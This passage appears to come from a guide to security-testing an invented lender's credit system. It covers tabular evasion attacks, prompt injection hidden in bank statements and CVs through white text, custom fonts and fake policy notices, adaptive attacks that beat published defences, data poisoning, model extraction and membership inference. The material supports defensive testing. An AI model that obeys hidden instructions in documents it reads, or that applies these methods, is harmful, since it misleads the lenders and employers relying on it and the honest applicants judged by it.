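*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) tested five gradient-based attacks, most of them familiar from image research, on four models and 11 datasets, none of which concerns credit or fraud. It measured how often each attack succeeded, how far it moved a record, how many features it changed and how often the result was a statistical outlier. On Adult, a census dataset, three of the attacks turned almost every record into an outlier, while DeepFool did so for 20% to 46% of records and C&W for 14% to 34%.

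The measure is useful because a fraud filter could catch many such outliers, but a record can be impossible without being an outlier. An income of $2,500, repayments of $1,000 and a debt ratio of 0.31 are each unremarkable but cannot occur together. Conversely, a genuine salary of $40,000 a month would stand out even though it is possible. He and colleagues do not measure whether the values in a record are consistent with each other, and a credit test needs that check as well.

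### Two ways to apply the same rules

Once testers have written down the constraints, they can discard invalid records after the attack or build the constraints into the attack itself. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on four public datasets, three on card or online fraud and one from Lending Club. In the Lending Club experiment, which had a test set of roughly 27,000 loans, both methods attacked the same neural network with the same limit on how far they could move each feature. Filtering afterwards left an average of 3.7 valid records that changed the model's decision. Building in the constraints, and also barring changes to features outside the attacker's control, produced 2,832.3.

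The Lending Club data explain much of the gap. A loan's monthly instalment is determined by its amount, interest rate and term. For example, a loan of $8,000 at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $265.71. An ordinary gradient attack changes the amount and the instalment separately, so almost every record it produces breaks the formula and the filter discards it. An attacker who fills in a form avoids this problem because the lender's software calculates the instalment. The 3.7 reflects a poorly designed attack, so a lender would be wrong to treat it as a measure of safety.

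On a dataset of online payments, building in the rules also increased the number of valid attacks, but barring changes to features that an attacker cannot reach lowered it again. Many records were possible in principle but out of the attacker's reach. Zeng and colleagues conclude that validity and the attacker's reach need separate checks, as the example of the invented applicant's $780 repayments illustrates.

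Their benchmark also includes XGBoost, a widely used method based on decision trees. It has no gradient to follow, so they attacked it by sending in altered records and watching the output. Filtering changed which model looked most robust, so a lender could buy the wrong model because of a detail in the test method. A simple defence, pulling extreme values back to within three standard deviations of the average, did not reliably stop the attacks, probably because a valid forgery seldom needs an extreme value.

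### What a perturbation budget measures

Many tests use a simpler limit called a perturbation budget, written *ε*, which caps how far the attack may move any single feature, on a scale common to all features. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, attacked a small neural network for credit scoring. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance. With a budget of 0.05, PGD reduced AUROC from 0.735 to 0.658 and accuracy from 81.3% to 74.3%. AUROC was still about 0.71 with a budget of 0.01, but dropped to about 0.56 with a budget of 0.10.

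These figures show how sensitive the model is to many small errors that all push in the wrong direction. The test is useful and easy enough to run on every new version, but it imitates fraud poorly. If changes are measured in standard deviations, as in the paper's example, and monthly incomes at the invented lender have a standard deviation of $1,500, a budget of 0.05 allows income to change by $75. The applicant needs a change of $700, so the test excludes the forgery that worked. It also allows small changes to dozens of other features at once, including some that come from the bureau unless the testers lock them.

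Baviskar keeps each feature within a plausible range and bars changes to some fixed ones, but acknowledges that these limits apply mainly to individual features and do not yet cover rules that link features. The impossible record with a ratio of 0.31 would pass such a check. The attack is also untargeted, so getting a good borrower refused counts as a success just as getting a bad one approved does, although a fraudster wants only the approval.

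The paper's estimate of financial damage has a similar flaw. It calculates expected loss by multiplying the probability of default, the share of the loan lost in a default, and the amount owed. Under attack, this figure rises by about 5%, from 15,071 to 15,841 in notional units. Only the model's prediction seems to change, so the increase means the model predicts more defaults. But an applicant who forges a higher salary makes the model predict fewer defaults, so successful fraud would lower the expected loss while raising the lender's real losses. The study is also a single-author preprint that does not name its dataset, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

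### Fraudsters without gradients

Critics can fairly object that loan fraudsters do not compute gradients, but work by trial and error and tell others what succeeded. He et al. acknowledge that full knowledge of the model is often unrealistic. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026), which tests attacks on peer-to-peer loan data, also acknowledges that its methods do not fully capture what borrowers can feasibly change, what they stand to gain or how lenders verify their claims.

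The search at BGL BNP Paribas is closer to trial and error, since it used no gradients and altered records partly at random. But it had access to the model's exact probability after every attempt, and the full search scored up to 400,000 candidates for each starting request. Even if it had stopped after about 200 rounds, when the amounts had reached the system's maximum, it would have scored about 8,000. A fraudster making 8,000 attempts would have to send almost as many applications as the invented lender receives in a month, and would learn only whether each one succeeded.

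Still, a fraudster may need very few attempts. Suppose he knows that an applicant with an income of $2,500 is refused and a similar one with $4,500 gets the loan. He tries $3,500, which is approved, then $3,000, which is refused, then $3,250, which is approved. After three applications, he knows the cut-off to within $250 and has received two loans. He may not even need to find the cut-off if nobody checks approved applications, because he can claim $4,500 every time.

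This weakens the case for seeking the smallest change more than the case for automated testing. Distance is a proxy for the effort of a forgery and the risk of getting caught, but typing $4,500 into a PDF is no harder than typing $3,200. Simonetto and colleagues note that nobody had compared measures of how noticeable a change is with the judgement of human reviewers. Keeping changes small probably matters where a reviewer or a fraud filter checks the files. For the invented lender's automatic approvals, testers should instead ask how much effort each forgery takes and how likely the lender is to discover it.

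The objection is therefore a reason not to treat an attack success rate as a forecast of fraud, but it does little to show that such tests are useless. Testers have a week or two, while fraudsters have years and learn from each other. Access to the model lets a tester make up for the shorter time, and an applicant can use a weakness the search finds without knowing any mathematics. An insider might also leak the model, or an outsider might build a copy of it. A failed search doesn't prove that trial and error would fail too. CPGD found no weakness in five models that a better attack defeated, and a search that allows only small changes to the inputs never tries a large lie.

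A sensible test of the loan system would use both approaches. The testers would first search for manipulations with full access to the scoring model and a list of what applicants can actually change. Then someone without that access would forge documents for the most promising ones and submit them through the ordinary form on the isolated copy. A manipulation could fail at this stage if the language model misreads the forged salary or a check against the bureau record catches it. One that works is much stronger evidence than a row of altered numbers, and the testers should report how many applications it took.

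### Falsified and honestly improved records

A scoring model treats a record with an income of $3,200 the same way whether the applicant edited a PDF or found a better job. The system also correctly approves her if she pays off a credit card and her repayments fall from $1,000 to $780. The same search could provide honest advice about what would get her loan approved.

A forged salary doesn't change a borrower's chance of repaying, so the model's new answer is wrong, whereas a real pay rise probably improves that chance, so the new answer may well be right. Tests on historical data don't account for this difference. The tester changes the record of a borrower who defaulted and assumes that the borrower would still have defaulted. That assumption is sound for falsified data, but nobody knows whether it holds for a change the borrower could really have made, such as asking for a smaller loan.

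The same doubt applies to part of the BGL BNP Paribas result. The search altered the size of the requested overdraft, among other things. If asking for a larger overdraft made approval more likely, the bank's model had a serious problem, but a customer could have exploited it without falsifying anything. Because the features are secret, outsiders cannot tell how many of the successful attacks relied on false information.

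Some applicants will fall in between. One might borrow $2,000 from her brother to keep her account out of overdraft for three months, then pay him back when the lender's loan arrives. Every line on her bank statements is genuine, but she is no more likely to repay the lender. Another might have a friend send her money every month with "salary" in the payment reference, which is a false statement in a real transaction. The lender's objective that "the system approves no loan on falsified income" covers the friend's transfers but not the brother's loan. If the lender wants protection against both, it needs a second objective, such as that temporary deposits do not change a decision.

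Testers can handle this by recording, next to each flipped decision, what the applicant would have to do to cause it. If she would have to claim $700 a month that she does not earn, the flip is a security finding. If she would have to pay off a credit card, the system is working as intended, and the testers should exclude the flip from the success rate. If she would have to ask for a larger loan, the people who validate the model should handle the problem, and the testers should report it to the lender even though nobody has lied.

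## Hidden instructions in documents that language models read

An applicant in the invented loan system could use prompt injection, the technique that Carroll and Curry tried without success on the McHire bot. Instead of forging her salary to deceive the scoring model, she would leave every transaction on her bank statements unchanged and add a sentence addressed to the language model that reads them. If that sentence made the language model report a monthly salary of $3,500 instead of $2,500, her score would fall from 12% to 9%, and the lender would pay out without anyone opening her file.

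Conventional software can keep commands and data apart. A program that adds up the deposits on a bank statement treats the words beside each deposit only as characters to store. A language model receives the lender's instructions and the applicant's statement as one run of text. Allahbakhsh and colleagues attribute prompt injection to this mixing. A developer can mark where the statement begins and train the model to ignore commands after the mark, but the model still infers from the text which words to act on, and sometimes infers wrongly. CVs, insurance claims and medical notes carry the same risk, since someone with a stake in the decision often writes or supplies them.

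The statement reader cannot approve a loan, but the scoring model uses its numbers without checking them. Security specialists call this a confused deputy problem, in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority.

### Text that people cannot see

A reviewer might notice an instruction that an applicant typed in plain black letters, so attackers usually hide theirs. They can use white letters on a white page, one-point type, or text placed beyond the edge of the page. A PDF can also store characters that never appear on the page but that text-extraction software may still read.

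In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) checked which tools let hidden text through. White text and tiny text passed through PyMuPDF, a common extraction library, and through ChatGPT's web service. Google's Gemini web service ignored both. Mistral OCR, a document reader, passed on the hidden text when given the PDF but not when given an image of the page.

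Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, used a subtler method, a custom font that displays characters as different ones. A person sees an ordinary copyright notice, but the extracted text contains an instruction. Having the model read images of the pages should defeat this too, because the images show only the notice. It would not stop an instruction in visible print, such as one written in the reference on a bank transfer.

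Job applicants already hide text in their CVs. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, ran a detector on 196,682 CVs from hireEZ, a recruitment software company, and it flagged 2,030, about 1%. In the collection covering the longer period, the rate stayed between 0.6% and 0.8% from 2019 to 2023, rose to about 1.2% in 2024 and fell to 0.67% in late 2025. More than 90% of the flagged CVs contained no instructions. The applicants had hidden lists of skills or invented experience, which also works on older keyword-matching software. Zhang and colleagues count this as prompt injection, though it is more like forging a salary figure than giving the model an instruction.

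They call the 1% a conservative lower bound, which is too confident. Their manual checks imply that about 14% of the detector's alarms were false. They also inspected 100 CVs that two detectors had passed and found nothing hidden, but a sample that small can't rule out that up to 3% of such CVs contain something hidden. Among the 61,151 CVs that both detectors passed, 3% would be about 1,800 missed cases.

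### OWASP's procedure, applied to bank statements

OWASP has a detailed procedure for testing resistance to prompt injection. Testers start by collecting known attacks from a public repository or a testing tool, and check that the collection covers the main strategies, such as overriding earlier instructions, posing as the operator and encoding the text to disguise it. They set aside any attack whose success the organisation would accept, which for a lender might include an applicant getting its statement reader to write a poem.

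Next, testers tailor the attacks to the decision. Off-the-shelf collections mostly contain attacks meant to produce offensive output or leak secrets, whereas a loan applicant would want the model to overstate her salary, overlook a bounced payment or count a loan from her brother as income. Someone who wants her refused would try the opposite. Each attack needs an automatic check of whether it worked. For the lender, the check would compare the income the model extracted with the true income in the test file, and the model's decision with its decision on the same file without the attack.

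The attack has to be submitted the way real documents are, so the lender's testers would put the text into a PDF and upload it through the application form on the isolated copy. Pasting it straight into the model's input would skip the extraction software and the filters. Keuper's main experiment skipped them because he placed the injected sentence in front of text he had already extracted. It showed how the models respond but didn't measure how often a complete attack succeeds.

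For systems that retrieve documents from a collection, OWASP advises testers to confirm that the planted text reaches the model before they judge how the model responds. The lender should do the same. If the text never reaches the model, the test doesn't show whether the model would resist it, and a new PDF library could later let the text through.

Testers then vary the attacks by rewording them, reformatting them or encoding the words differently. This mostly tests the filters, since a filter that recognises one phrasing may miss another. Testers also run each attack several times.

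OWASP tells testers to assume, when they judge the harm, that attackers know all of these attacks. The likelihood of an attack then depends mainly on whether someone can get text into the input unnoticed, which is easy for an applicant who uploads her own statements. OWASP also warns against dismissing a severe outcome because it was rare in the test. An attack that works once in 50 attempts would probably fail for a single applicant, but a gang with 500 false identities could expect it to work about ten times.

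Finally, the testers rerun all their tests regularly, at least before each deployment, and add new attacks as they appear. A hosted model can also change without the lender doing anything.

### Measuring the decision

An ordinary reply from a language model can cost the lender $8,000, even though some strange replies harm no one. The table shows three invented results for an applicant whose true income is $2,500.

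| Reply to the hidden sentence | Income used | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remark about the hidden sentence, then the true income | $2,500 | 12% | Refused |
| A slightly higher income | $2,800 | 11% | Refused |
| A much higher income and nothing unusual | $3,500 | 9% | Approved |

Only the third result violates the lender's objective, but a tester who searched the replies for odd text would miss it and report the first. The second shows that the attack can affect the model's behaviour, and the same attack might succeed for someone closer to the cut-off.

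Average effects can mislead in a similar way, because they don't show how many papers crossed the line between rejection and acceptance. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025) found that embedding an instruction in 1,441 scientific papers raised a language model's ratings by only about 0.35 points, to an average of 7.21. Li and colleagues counted the crossings by giving 898 papers to 12 models and recording how many of those originally rated below 8 out of 10 reached 8 or more once they contained the hidden instruction. A substantial fraction did, though the fraction differed sharply between model families.

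Testers also need the result for the same file without the hidden instruction. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested a hidden request for a positive review in two papers given to GPT-4o. The model had already rated the papers 8.3 and 8 on average without the request, so the high ratings afterwards did not show that it had worked.

Keuper's experiment shows how to avoid this problem. He gave ten models 1,000 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and added a sentence of praise, a sentence of criticism or nothing. Mistral Medium recommended acceptance for 99% of the papers with no added sentence, 100% with the praise and none with the criticism, so a test using only praise would have made the model look strongly resistant. GPT-5-mini went from 54% to 100% with praise and to 0% with criticism. The human reviewers' ratings favoured acceptance 43% of the time. The lender's testers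 should likewise use files on both sides of the cut-off and try to push the decision in both directions.

The wording of the operator's own request also matters. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) reports tests in which hidden prompts had no effect when the reviewer had explicitly asked for critical comments. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) studied bias audits of language models in hiring, credit and urgent care. Its tests requested the same judgement as a rating from 1 to 5, a yes or no, a ranking of four applications, or a call to a software function. It concluded that differences in the form of the request can matter as much as demographic bias. A lender whose system asks a model for an income figure therefore learns little from a test that asks the same model whether an applicant seems creditworthy.

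### Experiments on CV screening

In *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested attacks on 150 pairs of real LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements. They hid four kinds of content in the profiles: a command to rate the candidate highly, relevant keywords, invented experience, and a false notice that the employer had relaxed its requirements. They tried each in four positions. An attack succeeded if the model moved the candidate up a class, for example from no match to potential match.

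The false notice worked best on most models. With GPT-4o mini, it succeeded 97.5% of the time, compared with 12.6% for the direct command and 6.6% for the keywords. A tester who used only direct commands would have thought this model fairly safe. The equivalent for the lender would be a sentence written to look like an update to its lending policy, which a general collection of attacks is unlikely to contain.

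A model's settings also made a large difference. About 95% of attacks on GPT-5 mini succeeded at its minimal reasoning setting and about 21% at its high setting, though the prompts seem to have differed too. A lender that switched to a cheaper setting could invalidate a good test result without changing the model. Oddly, the 95% rate barely varied with the position of the attack. Testing a harmless hidden sentence of the same length would have shown whether the model was following the attack's instructions or reacting to any extra text.

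Three people with experience in software and machine-learning hiring also judged 61 of the pairs. They agreed on whether the candidate was a match in only 25 cases, so the researchers measured success against the model's own answer without an attack rather than a correct answer. All three rejected the candidate in 19 cases. The models also rejected about 95% of those candidates without an attack, but accepted 42% under attack. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that injection can help plainly unsuitable candidates as well as borderline ones.

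In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) had two models rank ten synthetic CVs for an IT support job. Half the candidates had ten years of experience and half had five. The researchers added one sentence to one CV, either a compliment or an instruction to rank the candidate above everyone else. The table gives the average number of places gained.

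| Candidate with the added sentence | DeepSeek-V3.2, compliment | DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, compliment | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years of experience | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Five years of experience | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Baxi and colleagues conclude that weaker candidates can occasionally overtake stronger ones, which understates the result for DeepSeek-V3.2 with the instruction. If the model normally ranks by experience, the weaker candidates hold places six to ten, averaging eight, so a gain of 6.5 places puts them near the top, ahead of almost everyone with twice their experience. Whether this changes who gets an interview depends on the length of the shortlist, which the experiment did not include.

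When all the candidates were equally experienced, the advantage disappeared once about 80% of them used the same trick, because they could not all rank first. A lender can't count on the same protection, because its 10% cut-off doesn't limit the number of approvals. If one sentence works, every applicant who copies it can get a loan. Testers should therefore test ranking systems with several attackers at once and, for systems with a fixed cut-off, estimate the loss if an attack spreads.

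These percentages are a poor guide to any current product because vendors have since released newer models. The lender could use the same methods but would have to measure its own rates.

### What the defences cost

Mu and colleagues also tested two defences. The simpler one was an extra instruction to reject any candidate who tried to cheat. The other was a model trained on 10,000 general examples, each with an unrelated instruction inserted into the text, so that it learned to flag that instruction and not obey it. The attack success rates below are averages over all four positions.

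| Defence | Attack success | Candidates accepted when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | 46.2% |
| Instruction to reject cheats | 32.1% | 33.7% |
| Additional training | 26.8% | 35.9% |
| Both | 16.0% | 26.8% |

The combination stopped more than half of the successful attacks, but it also cut the acceptance of honest candidates by about two-fifths. An employer that saw only the attack results might buy it without knowing about that loss. The instruction to reject cheats had almost no effect on the false notice about job requirements, which still succeeded about 81% of the time.

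Telling the model to flag any bank statement containing an attempt to manipulate it also creates a new attack if the lender refuses those applicants. Someone with a grudge could send an applicant one dollar with a crude instruction in the payment reference. Her genuine statement would then contain an apparent attempt to cheat, and she would lose the loan. It would be safer to send flagged files to a reviewer and let the applicant explain.

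### Attackers who adapt

In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations published strong evidence against relying on such defences. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to get forbidden output from a model. They used adaptive attacks, adjusting each one to the defence it faced, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero.

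Two of the defences reworded the model's instructions to emphasise the real task. With these defences in place, the fixed attacks in a public benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but a program that kept rewriting its attack in response to the results succeeded more than 95% of the time. The researchers got past three of the four filters more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. A penetration test that only replays a fixed list of attacks can therefore prove that a loan system is vulnerable, but a clean result is weak evidence that the system can withstand attackers who adjust to its defences.

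A loan applicant is in a weaker position than these attackers, who had plenty of computing power and could see a filter's confidence score after each attempt. She learns only whether she got the loan. However, many filters are free to download, so a fraudster could practise on a copy. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 people, with only limited information about the systems, together broke every defence. On a subset of the same tasks, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Both results are reasons to give human testers time to improvise and details of the defences.

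The researchers also caution that automatic raters, models that judge whether an attack worked, can be fooled. This is less of a problem for the lender because an approval is recorded and needs no interpretation.

More recent work has improved the detection of hidden text but hasn't solved the wider problem. Zhang and colleagues first tried three general detectors on 10,000 CVs, of which 100 contained hidden content. PromptGuard found only five of the 100 and PromptArmor seven, because both look for commands and a hidden list of skills doesn't resemble one. DataSentinel found 87, but it flagged nearly every CV, so fewer than 1% of its alarms were correct.

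The researchers' own detectors look for text that a person could not see. One checks the size, colour and visibility of the letters, then asks a language model whether the suspicious parts are attempts at manipulation. The other compares a picture of each page with the extracted text. About 86% of the first detector's alarms and 93% of the second's were correct. Even the slower one costs little more than a cent per CV. At that price, checking the lender's 300,000 statements a year would cost roughly $4,000.

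Zhang and colleagues did not test these detectors against people trying to evade them. An attacker who knows the first detector's thresholds could make the text just visible enough to pass. The font trick would probably get past that detector too, because the page shows normal letters in a normal colour. Comparing the picture with the text should catch the font trick, but neither method is designed to catch an instruction that anyone can read.

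The lender can also limit what a misled model can do. A simple program could add up the salary deposits and send the file to a reviewer if the total differs from the language model's figure. Baxi and colleagues recommend extra scrutiny near decision thresholds, which for the lender could mean reviewing approvals with scores between 8% and 10%. This review would have caught the applicant with a score of 9%, but an adaptive tester would then try to make the model report a salary of $4,500.

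## Attacks through training data, model queries, explanations and reviewers

A forged salary or a hidden sentence affects one application. Attackers can do more lasting damage by influencing the records the developer uses to retrain the model, because this changes how the system treats later applications. They can also query the system and study its explanations to plan a better forgery. If the system still rejects their application, they can try to hurry or overload the person who reviews the decision.

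### Teaching a model with small frauds

Data poisoning means corrupting training data so that the model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker can do this without access to the database if the system learns from its own approved cases. Suppose a gang creates 40 false applicants for the invented lender, who all claim to have worked as cleaners for two years and use new accounts at the same online bank. Each borrows $500 on forged bank statements and repays it early. The lender records 40 good borrowers, and each weekly retraining makes the model more likely to rate that profile as safe. Then 40 more applicants with the same profile borrow $8,000 each and repay nothing. The gang gains $320,000, less the interest it paid on the small loans.

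In *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (2023), Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated a comparable attack on bank fraud detection, using real transfers from an Italian bank and mostly artificial frauds. Their attacker controls the online accounts of 30 customers through malware. He studies each victim's spending, drafts a transfer with a plausible amount and time, and tests it on his own fraud detector. If the detector flags the transfer, he lowers the amount and tries again. Once a transfer passes, he submits it to the bank. If the bank's model accepts the transfer, the bank records it as legitimate, and it retrains the model on its records every one or two weeks. The attacker then raises the amounts and repeats the process for two months. If the bank catches a single fraud against a customer, it blocks that customer's account.

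The table gives the average results over three strategies, from cautious to greedy, for an attacker who knows nothing about the bank's model. The last column shows the loss when the bank also trains its model on artificial frauds that imitate the attack.

| Bank's model | Poisoned share of transactions | Stolen | Stolen despite the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with an anomaly detector | 0.015% | €53,000 | €49,000 |
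| Random forest | 0.015% | €55,000 | €4,000 |
| XGBoost | 0.021% | €187,000 | €1,000 |
| Logistic regression | 0.019% | €256,000 | €63,000 |
| Neural network | 0.022% | €267,000 | €114,000 |
| Support vector machine | 0.020% | €291,000 | €25,000 |

In a dataset of about 476,000 transactions, these shares come to roughly 70 to 100 transfers. The experiment does not show how much of the loss was due to poisoning. Every accepted fraud both stole money and altered the training data, and the main experiment has no run in which the bank retrained without the frauds. Retraining weekly instead of fortnightly made no substantial difference, so the attacker's skill at imitating customers may have mattered more than the poisoning. Accepted frauds also became part of each customer's spending history, from which the bank's software computed features such as the average transfer. Even a model that never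 changed could therefore have classified a larger theft as normal. The attacker was also better equipped than "knows nothing" suggests, because the researchers trained his detector on older transfers from the same bank. They concede that such data would be difficult to get.

*Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection* (2023) doubts that poisoning is practical, because live systems process so many transactions that even many fraudsters working in parallel would struggle to inject enough to affect training. It considers evasion the greater danger. The argument about volume is convincing for an attacker who wants to degrade the whole model, but a gang that wants one kind of applicant approved only has to outweigh the training records that resemble its own.

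The number of records needed depends heavily on the model. In *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a single false record aimed at each target changed the answer of random forests for 94% to 100% of targets on five datasets. The same attack worked on 23% to 100% of targets with CatBoost, another method based on decision trees, and on at most 5% with logistic regression. Yet logistic regression was among the easiest models to rob in the Italian experiment, which further suggests that evasion accounted for much of the success there.

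Ordinary accuracy checks can miss a targeted attack. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) relabelled 48 truck recordings as cars, and the resulting model mistook 95.7% of trucks for cars. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up only about 3% of the data, so even a complete failure on trucks could lower accuracy by no more than about three percentage points. The 48 recordings were 0.5% of the training data but about a sixth of all the trucks. The lender's testers should likewise measure the score of the targeted profile, and report poisoned records as a share of similar records as well as of the whole table.

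*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that poisoning cut the share of fraudulent insurance claims a model caught from 88% to 47%. According to *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), the attack flipped 5% of the labels. But the reported accuracy, detection rate and F1 score (which combines missed frauds and false alarms) imply that about 8% of the test claims were fraudulent before the attack and about 20% after it. The results from before and after the attack therefore don't seem to come from the same test data, so the reported drop deserves less weight.

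### A poisoning test on a copy of the pipeline

To test for the gang's attack, the lender's testers need copies of the training table, the training code and the rules that decide which loans enter the table. They start with an $8,000 application from a cleaner with the chosen profile, which the current model scores at 12% and refuses. Over eight simulated weeks, they submit 40 small applications to the copied system. Only approved applications enter the copied training table, marked as repaid. After each week, the testers retrain the model as the developer would and score the $8,000 application again.

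They also repeat the eight weeks without the small loans, because retraining can change a score even without an attack. Suppose the score falls to 9% with the small loans and stays between 11.7% and 12.2% without them. The system has failed if the lender's objective was that no group of 50 or fewer borrowers can turn a refusal into an approval through its own repayments. The testers should also report how long the attack would take in practice. If loans enter the table only after full repayment, eight simulated weeks could correspond to a year.

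The model correctly learned that people with this profile repaid their $500 loans. But these borrowers had faked their incomes and chose to repay, so their repayments should not count as evidence that similar applicants would repay $8,000. The lender could confirm incomes before adding a loan to the training table, limit the combined weight of loans that share a bank or a device, and score a fixed set of suspicious applications with every new model before it goes live.

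Removing odd-looking records is less promising. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) studied poisoning of linear regression on loan and other data, and proposed a defence. Paladini and colleagues explain that this defence discards records that fit the model badly, whereas their frauds imitate the victim's normal behaviour. The anomaly detectors they tried gave no consistent benefit for the same reason. Their own defence alters details of real transfers, such as the recipient and the internet connection, labels the results as fraud and adds those that fooled the model to its training data. It worked well for most models but increased false alarms by 13% to 83%. An attacker with full knowledge of the system still stole money, though 18% to 84% less.

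### Copying a model with queries

In model extraction, an attacker builds a working copy of a model from its outputs to queries. The attacker needs a few realistic records to start from and a way to submit many more. Researchers usually measure success by fidelity, the share of new records on which the copy and the original give the same output.

*CUTPURSE* (Magara, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that copies models that use tabular data. It first combines known records into new ones that differ from each other as much as possible while remaining plausible. Next, it takes two records that the model judges differently and queries a point between them. The answer shows which side of that point the decision boundary is on, and the attack repeats this step eight times to locate the boundary more precisely. It then uses the remaining queries to test changes to one feature at a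 time. With 1,000 queries to models trained on the Adult census data, the copies agreed with the originals on 71% to 90% of new records, depending on the type of model.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because about three-quarters of the people in Adult belong to the lower-income class. A "copy" that always predicted that class would probably match most models at least three-quarters of the time. The attacker also receives probabilities instead of just decisions, and the researchers assume that the attacker knows the type of model. An applicant to the invented lender learns only whether she got the loan, and 1,000 applications would be more than half of the lender's normal weekly volume. The risk would be much greater if the lender offered comparison websites an instant eligibility check that returned a score.

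A copy of the model is most useful for evasion. An attacker can use it to run a search like the one at BGL BNP Paribas on his own computer and submit only the most promising forgery.

Proofpoint's email filter put its scores in email headers, the technical lines that accompany a message. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail*, an entry in the US database of known vulnerabilities, describes how an attacker could collect these scores, build a copycat model, and use it to learn how to write malicious emails that the real filter would score more favourably. MITRE's *CVE-2019-20634* links to the researchers' code and their 2019 slides from DerbyCon, a security conference.

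Neither entry records how often the crafted emails got through. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10. Still, the listing shows that a model's ordinary output can be a security vulnerability.

For the invented loan system, a copy's high fidelity alone shouldn't count as a failure, because the copy can agree with the system on all the easy cases and still be wrong near the cut-off. The testers could build a copy using a realistic number of queries, design 20 forgeries with it, and submit them to the isolated system alongside 20 designed without it. If 12 of the first group and three of the second got loans, the copy would have helped considerably.

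The lender can make copying harder by returning decisions without scores, limiting queries per person and device, and looking for long series of nearly identical applications. But it can't rely on these limits alone. The attacker in the Italian experiment built his detector from old data instead of queries, and 49% to 83% of the frauds he submitted without knowledge of the bank's model got through.

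### Finding out who was in the training data

Membership inference uses a model's answers to learn whether a particular person's record was in its training data. A successful attack on the lender's model would reveal that someone had borrowed from the lender before, which an employer or a former spouse might want to know. The objective that no applicant can read another's file would not cover this attack, so the lender needs another objective that does.

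Models often respond slightly differently to records they have trained on, for example with more confidence. *TabPATE* (2026) measures this for tabular models that read a set of example records whenever they make a prediction. The attacker builds many practice sets, half with the person's record and half without, and notes a signal *s* from the model's answer each time. The real system's answer then gives a score:

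*score = log (p_in(s) / p_out(s))*

Here *p_in* and *p_out* describe how likely the signal is with and without the record. A positive score suggests the person was in the data. The attacks revealed some leakage even when the model returned only a decision.

Results on financial data are mixed. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews an attack tested on HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit. The attack used the distance between a person's record and the nearest alternative that would have changed the decision. When the researchers set it to wrongly flag 1% of people outside the training data as part of it, it correctly flagged 5.13% of those inside. Several tests of the same attack on other datasets did little better than chance.

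How worrying that is depends on what share of the people the attacker tests are in the training data. If half of them are, about 84% of those he flags are in the data. If he tests 10,000 people and only 100 are in the data, he flags about five of those 100 and 99 of the others, so about 95% of his flags are wrong.

The lender's testers can measure this more easily than an outsider because they can get the list of training records. They would run the attack on 1,000 people from the list and 1,000 similar people who are not on it. The lender might count it as a failure if the attack identified more than 2% of the people on the list while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. A possible remedy is differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to limit the influence of any one record. In a study of brain-signal data that Oksuz and colleagues cite, differential privacy reduced the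 leakage but made the system less useful.

### What a refusal letter gives away

The invented lender's refusal letter gives the applicant's debt ratio and two bounced payments as the main reasons. A fraudster learns from this what to forge. If the letter added that she would have got the loan with a ratio of 0.31, he would also learn what ratio to aim for. That addition is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a nearby case with a different outcome and so reveals a point close to the decision boundary. The fraudster who needed three applications to find an income cut-off to within $250 might need only one such letter.

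Counterfactuals also help attackers copy the model. In an experiment that Oksuz and colleagues review, a copy built with 1,000 queries agreed with the original about 93% of the time on the Adult data. The attacker knew how common each feature's values were but not how the features related to each other. This figure is not directly comparable with the *CUTPURSE* results because the set-ups differ. *From Counterfactuals to Trees* (2025) describes an attack that copies random forests exactly, including some trained on COMPAS, a dataset about the risk of reoffending. The attack assumes that the attacker can request the nearest counterfactual within any region they choose, which Magara and colleagues note that deployed services rarely allow.

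Lists of reasons seem to be much less useful for copying a model. Magara and colleagues tested two common explanation tools. LIME slightly alters a record many times and fits a simple formula to the model's outputs, while SHAP estimates how much each feature contributed to the output. The researchers ran an existing extraction attack on 30 combinations of dataset and model, varying either the features that the tool ranked highest or features chosen at random. On average, using the rankings made the copies 0.16 percentage points worse with SHAP and 0.64 points worse with LIME, and neither difference was distinguishable from zero. LIME also returns ranges of values, which improved some copies by up to 41 points, but attackers could compute ranges that worked about as well from their own records.

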